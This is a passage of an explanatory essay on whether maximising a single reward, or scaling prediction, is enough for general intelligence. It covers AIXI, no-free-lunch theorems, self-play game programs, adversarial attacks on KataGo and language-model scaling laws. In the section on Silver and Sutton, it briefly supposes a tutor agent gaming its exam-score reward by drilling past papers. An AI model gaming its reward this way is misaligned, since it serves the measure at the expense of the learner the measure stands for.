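Here π is the agent's policy, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

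Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low. It gets a lot of reward in chess, which has little weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, because it can succeed where reward comes only from alternating between two actions.

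AIXI has the highest possible score. Υ is the reward a policy can expect if the environment is drawn at random with these weights, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward under such weights. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI. AIXI's top score therefore follows from the definitions and isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent.

AIXI also does not do best in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which one first action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, with the actions swapped between them, so any first action is catastrophic in one of the two. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its authors, state the guarantee more carefully as the claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward under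 AIXI's own weighting of environments.

This still substantially supports the in-principle reading of "enough", because maximising a single reward through exhaustive search gives maximal general competence on a reasonable measure. But it isn't the support Silver and colleagues wanted, since they expected breadth to come from living in one rich environment, whereas AIXI is prepared for every computable environment before it has observed anything. AIXI also has a model of the world, in the form of the weighted set of programs, and a perfect memory of its entire history, so it isn't evidence that an agent could do without them.

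### The price of the search

No computer can run AIXI. To weigh every program that fits the history, it would have to know which programs will eventually print the right output and which will run forever, and no algorithm can determine that in general. AIXI also doesn't distinguish between learning something and computing it. In Hutter's example, AIXI needs very little information to decrypt a message encrypted with RSA, because a short program can find the prime factors of the public key. AIXI doesn't penalise this program for its running time, even though it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

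Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and use at most *t* steps of computation per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its expected future reward. AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to some length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate this reward. At every decision, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits that passes the proof test.

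Each decision takes about *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. For programs of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A supercomputer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need 40,000 years for one decision if each program ran for a single step, and 40 billion years if each ran for a million. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time. The initial search through proofs would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Checking all proofs of 200 bits would take on the order of 10<sup>64</sup> steps.

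Hutter, who founded the theory, wrote that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", while admitting that these were very hard. He also recommended that anyone building a practical system include special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation needed. So he accepted the first reading of "enough" without expecting the third to hold in practice. Approximations have improved since, but Genewein and colleagues still describe them as impractical. Brute-force approximations need very rapidly increasing computing power to improve the score steadily.

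### No free lunch

One might hope that a cleverer general-purpose search could avoid this cost. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Let *f* be a problem, which assigns a score to every candidate solution, and let *s* be the list of scores a method has seen after trying *n* different candidates. For any two methods *A* and *B*,

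$$\sum_f P(s\mid f,n,A)=\sum_f P(s\mid f,n,B).$$

A method that moves towards better scores therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards worse scores or one that picks at random. In the theorem, only the number of candidates a method tries matters, not its computing time.

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, each holding either a coin or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes, starting with the left one. The "follower" opens the middle box next if the first had a coin, and the right-hand box if it was empty. The "contrarian" does the opposite, and a third searcher always opens the middle box. In six of the arrangements, at least two neighbouring boxes have the same contents, while in the other two, coins and empty boxes alternate.

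| Searcher | Coins found in the six clumped arrangements | Coins found in the two alternating ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Always middle | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Contrarian | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The totals must be equal because the first box provides no information about the others. Whatever it contained, each unopened box has a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

If the world contains only clumped arrangements, the totals no longer balance and the follower wins. But in the same world, the contrarian does worse than a searcher that ignores what it finds. Wolpert and Macready argue more generally that structure alone doesn't justify any particular method, because the method has to match the specific structure present. They express a method's performance in terms of its alignment with the problems it meets. On their account, algorithms for planning a salesman's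 route work well because years of research have fitted them to the routes that interest researchers.

How much the no free lunch theorem matters for general intelligence depends on how far real problems differ from an even spread over all possible ones, and they seem to differ enormously. Nearly all possible strings of data are close to random, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. An average over all problems is therefore mostly an average over noise. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that there is a free lunch in classification if simpler problems are more likely, and explains that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI gives structured problems more weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues similarly for practical systems that the problems people care about share a lot of structure,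 and that the biases of neural networks fit this structure well.

Both replies seem right to me but incomplete. Each relies on a bias towards simplicity, and people disagree about whether that bias needs a defence. Legg and Hutter treat Occam's razor as something intelligent agents generally use. They note that the expected answer on an IQ test after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

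### When the prior is bad

A preference for short programs also requires a choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This choice generally matters little for pure prediction. Translating between two languages takes a program of fixed length, so changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts, although Hutter had earlier called AIXI free of parameters and thought that it depended only slightly on the language.

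Their main construction is a *dogmatic prior*, a set of starting weights that favours one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, and gives reward 0 forever after any departure from it. In the two-button example, if the routine is "always press A" and the prior gives 99% weight to the possibility that pressing B ends all reward, pressing B first is worth about 0.14 instead of 13.6. AIXI therefore presses A for all ten steps. Pressing A provides no evidence about B, so the 99% weight never changes, however long the agent lives.

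In the general proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is a small number. The dogmatic environment has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) for as long as the agent obeys. Disobeying is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to bring more than ε. If the task is to predict bits, the routine could get only every third bit right, and AIXI would stick to it although tossing a coin would do better. With ε = 0.01, the language responsible can run any program from the original language with only seven extra bits, so in that respect it need not look very strange.

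So for any version of the Legg–Hutter measure, some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, a result Leike and Hutter call "Some AIXIs are Stupid". There are also versions of the measure on which doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter also undermine an older claim for AIXI, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true of every policy, because some environment always rewards exactly what that policy does.

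These results are a serious problem for the claim that an agent needs no built-in assumptions. AIXI already has unlimited computing power, so more of it can't repair a bad prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one that could be used to rule them out. Requiring each language to have a short translation to some reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dependence on the prior as a reason why AIXI can fail to converge to the best behaviour.

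Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best still available to it, whatever the language. To do this, it must try actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, because once no good option remains, even a very bad policy is the best available. The difficulty largely disappears in an important class of environments with simple dynamics, where the agent can always recover from a mistake, provided it looks further and further ahead. But many real mistakes are permanent. Hutter gives the example of a robot whose battery goes flat before it has learned about charging, and concludes that such a robot needs some abilities built in.

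### Where a useful bias could come from

Later work extends the theory but still needs a prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions and proves that a best policy still exists, so the in-principle result doesn't depend on expressing goals as rewards. AIXI also considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, the 2025 embedded framework addresses this by allowing environments that contain other universal agents.

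Anyone building a system still has to decide which bias to give it and work out how much computation and experience it then needs. The bias could come from training data rather than a list of facts about the world. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model to predict it. This would approximate a universal predictor with a bias towards the kinds of problems in the data. They argue that planning and search could then be added, though they leave open how closely today's systems match this description. In 2003, Hutter considered a biological version of the same idea, in which evolution may have stored so much useful information in human genes that no short algorithm could reach intelligence in a reasonable time without it. He wrote that engineers could copy that information into a machine, but that the important part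 would then be missing from the formula.

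## Search and self-play in games

In board games, researchers have come closest to relying only on scaling search and optimisation against a fixed objective. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, with winning as its only objective, and became stronger than any earlier player after a few weeks of games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A game of Go can last hundreds of moves and has a single result at the end, so the first question is how a program gets enough information from that result to improve.

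### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position *s* and outputs a probability for each move and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs are meaningless at first because the network's weights start out random.

The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first searches a tree of possible continuations, in a way that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced for AlphaGo Zero. The search consists of many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, always taking the move *a* with the highest value of

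$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here *Q* is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that took this move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries from this position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network and that the search has seldom tried.

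Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has made nine tries from a position with three legal moves. The square root of 9 is 3, which gives these values:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.257 | 0.257 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.300 | 0.300 |

The simulation selects B. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the average of every move along the path. If the evaluation is −0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C, the average for B falls from 0.2 to (3 × 0.2 − 0.6)/4 = 0. The totals are now 0.271 for A, 0.190 for B and 0.316 for C. The next simulation therefore tries C for the first time, although the network gave it a probability of only 10%.

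Suppose that after 800 simulations the search has tried A 600 times, B 160 times and C 40 times. The program turns these counts into search probabilities π of 75%, 20% and 5%, and during training it picks its move at random with those probabilities. They usually give stronger play than the network's original 60%, 30% and 10%, because they take account of what could happen several moves later, so the program trains the network to match them.

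The other target is the final result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities *p* are from the search's. In the example it is 0.739, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.687 if the network matched the search's 75%, 20% and 5% exactly. The last term, with a small constant *k*, discourages very large weights.

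The improved network then guides the search in the next games, so the search gets stronger and produces better targets. Added randomness keeps the games varied. In AlphaGo Zero, random noise made up a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the program occasionally explored moves to which the network had given a low probability.

MENACE, the matchbox machine, learned only from the result of each game. AlphaZero has the same kind of reward, but it also learns from a target for every legal move in every position it meets. Most of that detail comes from its search, which requires computing power and knowledge of the rules.

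### The results, and how much of them came from search

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and used 4.9 million games. The resulting player beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games as well as its own, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four. A second run, with a larger network and 40 days of training, produced a player that won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that was first trained on human games and used hand-designed features.

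Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, so in Go, learning from experience produced a stronger player than imitation did. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early.

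To measure what search contributes, the team compared the 40-day player's Elo ratings with and without search. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. That version scored 3,144 using its own search. The comparison understates the role of search, since the network had learned from search results throughout its training.

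The design of the network mattered too. In a separate comparison, the team trained several networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of image-recognition network added over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. People made both changes, and neither altered the objective. A supporter of the recipe can still call them improvements to a general-purpose learner.

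AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, at one minute per move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In a longer test with three hours per side for each game, it won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, *Science*). AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It won despite searching far less because its network directed the search to more promising moves.

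The trade-off between learning and search is fairly regular. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Hex suited the study because its difficulty is easy to vary by changing the board size. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared the strongest players with a program that plays perfectly at those sizes.

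Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. A network can thus store much of what a player would otherwise have to compute by search at every move.

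Strength rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump, as it might if a player suddenly learned a key idea. He points out that a very crude model gives the same odds. If each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins, a player with twice the power wins two times in three. He treats this as a curiosity until someone finds it in other games.

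Each extra row and column also multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take nearly 300 million times as much computation as on a 9×9 one. Superhuman play takes far less, which is one reason it was feasible in Go. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. If their formula carries over to Go and chess, which they leave open, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to a hundred times larger.

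### What the game supplies

AlphaZero's designers gave it no opening theory or advice about good moves, but the games themselves provided much that a learner would lack elsewhere.

The program has the exact rules of the game, so it can compute what would follow from any move, any number of times, before playing one. According to AlphaGo Zero's designers, the only other things they built in were a network laid out to match the grid of the board, the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, and a scoring method. AlphaZero's designers dropped the symmetries, which don't hold in chess, and used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of exploration noise. These lists are short, and anyone could quickly write the equivalent for another board game, but it is much harder to say what the equivalent would be for running a hospital.

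The score is also unambiguous, although even Go required a careful choice of scoring rules. The rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, so the designers used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final position.

Games are very easy for a program to repeat. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. A person playing day and night, at one hour per game, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Losing does no damage, and every game starts from the same position.

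Finally, self-play provides an opponent matched to the learner's strength. A learner that wins half its games gets one bit of information from each result, while one that wins or loses 99% of them gets only about 0.08 bits. Because the opponent is a copy of the learner, the games get harder as the learner improves, so a fixed objective can keep producing new problems. However, these problems all belong to the game being played.

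### Learning the rules, and starting from people

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, replaced the supplied rules inside the search with a model that it learns (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of the network turns the observed position into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the best moves and the final result from an internal state. MuZero searches in much the same way as AlphaZero, but through these internal states instead of real board positions.

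MuZero's model is trained only to predict reward, result and good moves over five imagined steps, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board and can ignore any detail that doesn't affect these predictions. MuZero still slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. Its model also held up when the program searched for ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training.

The same method set a new record on 57 Atari video games, for which earlier programs had not been given usable rules. To see what planning contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training in Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that learns the value of each action directly. The program then learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Extra search during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. They suggest that this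 was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

MuZero is good evidence that a system can learn a predictive model of its surroundings by pursuing a single reward, as one would expect from the reward-is-enough hypothesis. It doesn't show that a learner without built-in search would develop planning, because the designers built the search and designed it to use the learned model. MuZero also still needed the real game for practice. The game supplied the legal moves in the current position and the score, and MuZero could play it an enormous number of times. The record on Atari took 20 billion frames of experience, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that needed less experience used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still scored well above earlier programs given the same number of frames.

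In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and neither can see everything the other is doing. AlphaZero could start learning chess from random play because even random games sometimes end in checkmate. Random clicking in StarCraft almost never produces an army, let alone a sensible plan for using one, so DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating human games. According to Google DeepMind (2019), imitation alone produced a player that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then trained AlphaStar further with reinforcement learning.

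Plain self-play can also go in circles in a game like this. Suppose a learner plays rock, paper, scissors against its latest copy. If the copy always plays rock, the learner switches to paper, its next version switches to scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is a better player overall than the first. StarCraft has similar cycles, in which an early attack beats investing in growth, a solid defence beats the early attack, and growth beats the solid defence.

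The team's remedy was a league of opponents. *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (KDnuggets, 2019) describes how the main agents trained against themselves and against frozen copies of every past player, which discouraged them from forgetting how to beat old strategies. Other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses. Some trained only against the main agents and others against all past players, and the team could reset them to their starting point, trained on human games, to look for new weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar, trained in this league, ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

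AlphaStar supports the view that learners that are feasible to build will find very strong behaviour in difficult environments, but it also suggests that people still have to add something. Its designers had to decide what starting point to train it from and which opponents to train it against, decisions that had needed little thought in chess and Go.

### Narrow skill and hidden weaknesses

AlphaZero's training method is general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. AlphaZero started shogi from random moves, whereas a person who has learned chess brings useful knowledge to shogi, such as the habit of looking for forks and the idea of an exposed king.

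Skill learned by self-play can have serious weaknesses even within one game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. In the most successful attack, they led KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned it and won consistently without a computer's help.

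Self-play probably missed the weakness because it only prepares a learner for positions that it and its copies tend to reach. If no copy ever tries to capture a ring of stones, training does not penalise the learner for misjudging the ring. Reinforcement learning with a fixed objective also found the flaw, once the objective was to beat this particular opponent. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained for much the same purpose.

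KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. A later attacker, which used a larger and more elongated ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran more than 65,000 simulations per move. Another attack got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The win rates are well below the original 97%, so the defence helped, but neither it nor a large amount of extra search removed the underlying error.

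This doesn't affect the claim in principle, because perfect play would defeat every attacker, but it does limit what one can infer from a high rating. KataGo's rating summarised its results against opponents that played Go in roughly the usual way, and it poorly predicted its results against one that didn't. If this can happen in a game with exact rules, after many millions of games, one should expect it in less orderly environments too.

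### From games to the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that agents of this kind did not progress from simulation to reality. Games are closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, whereas the world poses open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Language models became much more general, but Silver and Sutton believe the field gave up the discovery of new knowledge to achieve this. As a remedy, they propose streams of experience lasting months or years instead of the length of a conversation.

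In this proposal, an agent would observe and act in the ordinary world through software, sensors and laboratory equipment, and its reward would come from the measurable consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton contrast this with rewarding actions that an expert judges to be good, which prevents an agent from finding strategies that the expert underrates. A health assistant could be rewarded based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor based on exam results. A second neural network would choose and combine such signals to suit the user's request, then adjust the combination if the user seemed dissatisfied.

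The weighting of heart rate against sleep changes in response to what happens, so the combination of the two isn't a fixed objective. Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat the user's feedback as the single overall reward, and the changing combination as a means of obtaining it. The objective is then fixed, but people have to keep supplying the information that a game's rules supply automatically.

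The proposal would replace a game's exact rules with a learned model of the world, like MuZero's, and its score with measured consequences. Fast repetition is harder to replace. Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and they count this slowness as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Suppose the health assistant has a million users and learns every three months whether each one's fitness has improved. It would take eleven years to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from chess in nine hours. Each result could carry far more detail than a win or a loss, so the comparison understates how much the assistant could learn, but the gap is still very large.

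The opponent of matching skill has no obvious replacement outside games either. Silver and Sutton expect an agent's experience to become more valuable as the agent improves. In self-play this happens automatically, because the opponent improves too, but a user's insomnia does not get easier or harder to suit what the assistant can currently learn. For this reason, some researchers use programs to generate practice tasks of suitable difficulty.

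Several earlier objections to the reward-is-enough hypothesis also apply to this proposal. Glukhov's doubts about learning to found companies by trial and error hold for any agent whose experiments are slow and expensive. His kitchen-robot warning is relevant too, since a tutor rewarded for exam results might drill its student on past papers and neglect conversation. Silver and Sutton answer that users would notice and the reward would change, just as people revise the targets they set each other when somebody games them. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. It also works only for harms that users can recognise in time. Vamplew and colleagues' objection to single rewards applies as well, because the proposal merges its signals into one number.

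Silver and Sutton's best evidence that the transition has begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This extends the recipe beyond games. But proof checking, like Go, has exact rules and definite results, and can be repeated as often as needed. AlphaProof, like AlphaStar, also had human examples to start from. It is therefore much weaker evidence that the recipe would work for goals such as improving someone's fitness or reducing carbon emissions.

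Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history. Its stated aim is superintelligence, which it is committed to reaching through reinforcement learning. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September it had hired six senior people as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

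These facts show how much investors are willing to stake on the approach, but they are not evidence that it works outside games. Kahn describes the method only in general terms, and Ineffable declined to comment beyond confirming the new hires. In building superintelligence, most of the problem is choosing a reward and a rich enough environment.

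## Predicting text at scale

Language models became general without a reward or an opponent. Their developers collect an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and train a neural network to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage is called *pretraining*, and the resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a *base model*. The objective is fixed, and the text doesn't respond to the model. A base model therefore shows how much general competence one fixed objective can produce from a record of other people's behaviour. Silver and colleagues expected such a record to be insufficient.

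### The loss on a token

Suppose the text so far is "The squirrel buried the", and the model gives "nut" a probability of 0.5, "acorn" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.2. If the next token is "acorn", the model's loss on it is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If the next two tokens are "under" and "the", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the losses are 1.61 and 0.22, so the average over the three tokens is 1.01. Training then changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable.

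A model minimises this loss by giving each word its actual probability. If "nut" follows in 60% of such sentences and "acorn" in 40%, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, while an overconfident model that gives 90% and 10% averages 0.98. No model can average below 0.67 here, because the remaining loss depends on which word the writer happened to choose.

Predicting text provides a very rich signal for improvement, because every token is a target and people have already written the text. AlphaZero got only one result per game and had to use search to turn it into detailed targets.

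### What is left to learn

Branwen's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts from what a model must learn to keep lowering this loss. It measures the loss in bits per character, where one bit is the cost of guessing between two equally likely options:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing (every possible byte is equally likely) |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
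| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Enough grammar and style to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What Branwen takes to be human performance |

As a language model improves, further reductions in its loss become smaller and harder to achieve. A model that can't tell whether Janelle is "he" or "she" loses about one bit by guessing. Over a 70-character sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. The remaining errors are even rarer, such as a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by keeping track of what the text is about. Branwen concludes that eliminating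 the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people call intelligence.

The argument has two parts. The first is that a model which predicted every text as well as a person could, including dialogues, exam questions and mathematics lessons, would have to understand them. The second is a bet that affordable networks trained on available text will learn to predict that well. Branwen had long found the first part logically sound but unconvincing, because it resembled the proofs about AIXI, which guarantee intelligence only with a computer that cannot be built. The necessary text might not exist, or a network might use all its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind about the second part.

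### GPT-3 and learning from examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The model received each task purely as text, typically 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new problem. Its parameters didn't change during these tests, so any benefit from the examples came from reading them.

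GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly, 80% of three-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain the result. When GPT-3 was wrong, it had often failed to carry a one, as a person might.

In another test, the model had to recover a word from a string with random symbols inserted between the letters. It got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. Such strings are rare in ordinary writing, so Brown and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the model learned the task from the examples, but they left open how often it was instead recognising a task from pretraining. However, no model in the series could read a word spelled backwards, and on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller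 models scored at chance and GPT-3 only somewhat higher.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, and its network had no special part for learning new tasks, yet it could learn them from examples in its prompt. This ability grew faster with model size than its ability to follow an instruction without examples. That is good evidence for the practical reading of "enough", at least for learning from examples.

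Branwen has since revised this account in a 2024 essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which still treats intelligence as broadly the result of applying enough computing power to a search over programs. But the essay notes that even GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, seems to predict the next token better than people do, while doing much worse than people at most other things. So the human score at the bottom of the table can't mark the point where a model begins to understand.

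A model can predict text better than a human reader on average and still not follow the argument. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, 990 might be routine and ten might depend on following an argument. A model that beats the reader by 0.02 on each routine token gains 19.8 in total. If it does worse by 1.5 on each of the other ten, it loses only 15, so its average is still better. Branwen suspects that people predict the more important tokens better, but leaves open how they do it. The conditional claim still holds for a model that matches people on every token, but the average loss that developers measure can't show whether a model does.

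### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger network or train a smaller one on more text. To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*L* is the loss per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because the text itself is partly unpredictable, as in the writer's choice between "nut" and "acorn".

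The team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives the following losses for it, first with the original constants and then with a later correction:

| Fit | *E* | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4/*N*<sup>0.3392</sup> = 0.085 | 410.7/*D*<sup>0.2849</sup> = 0.142 | 1.92 |
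| Corrected | 1.817 | 482.0/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> = 0.081 | 2,085.4/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup> = 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these results badly. One of the original paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which averaged errors instead of adding them and so stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which alone raises the estimated effect of limited text by about 13%.

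The mistake hardly affected the practical advice, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original formula gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters. The corrected one gives about 73 billion, very close to the size of the model they built. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why this ratio barely changes with the budget. The ratio varies as the budget to the power (α − β)/(α + β), and this exponent is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal.

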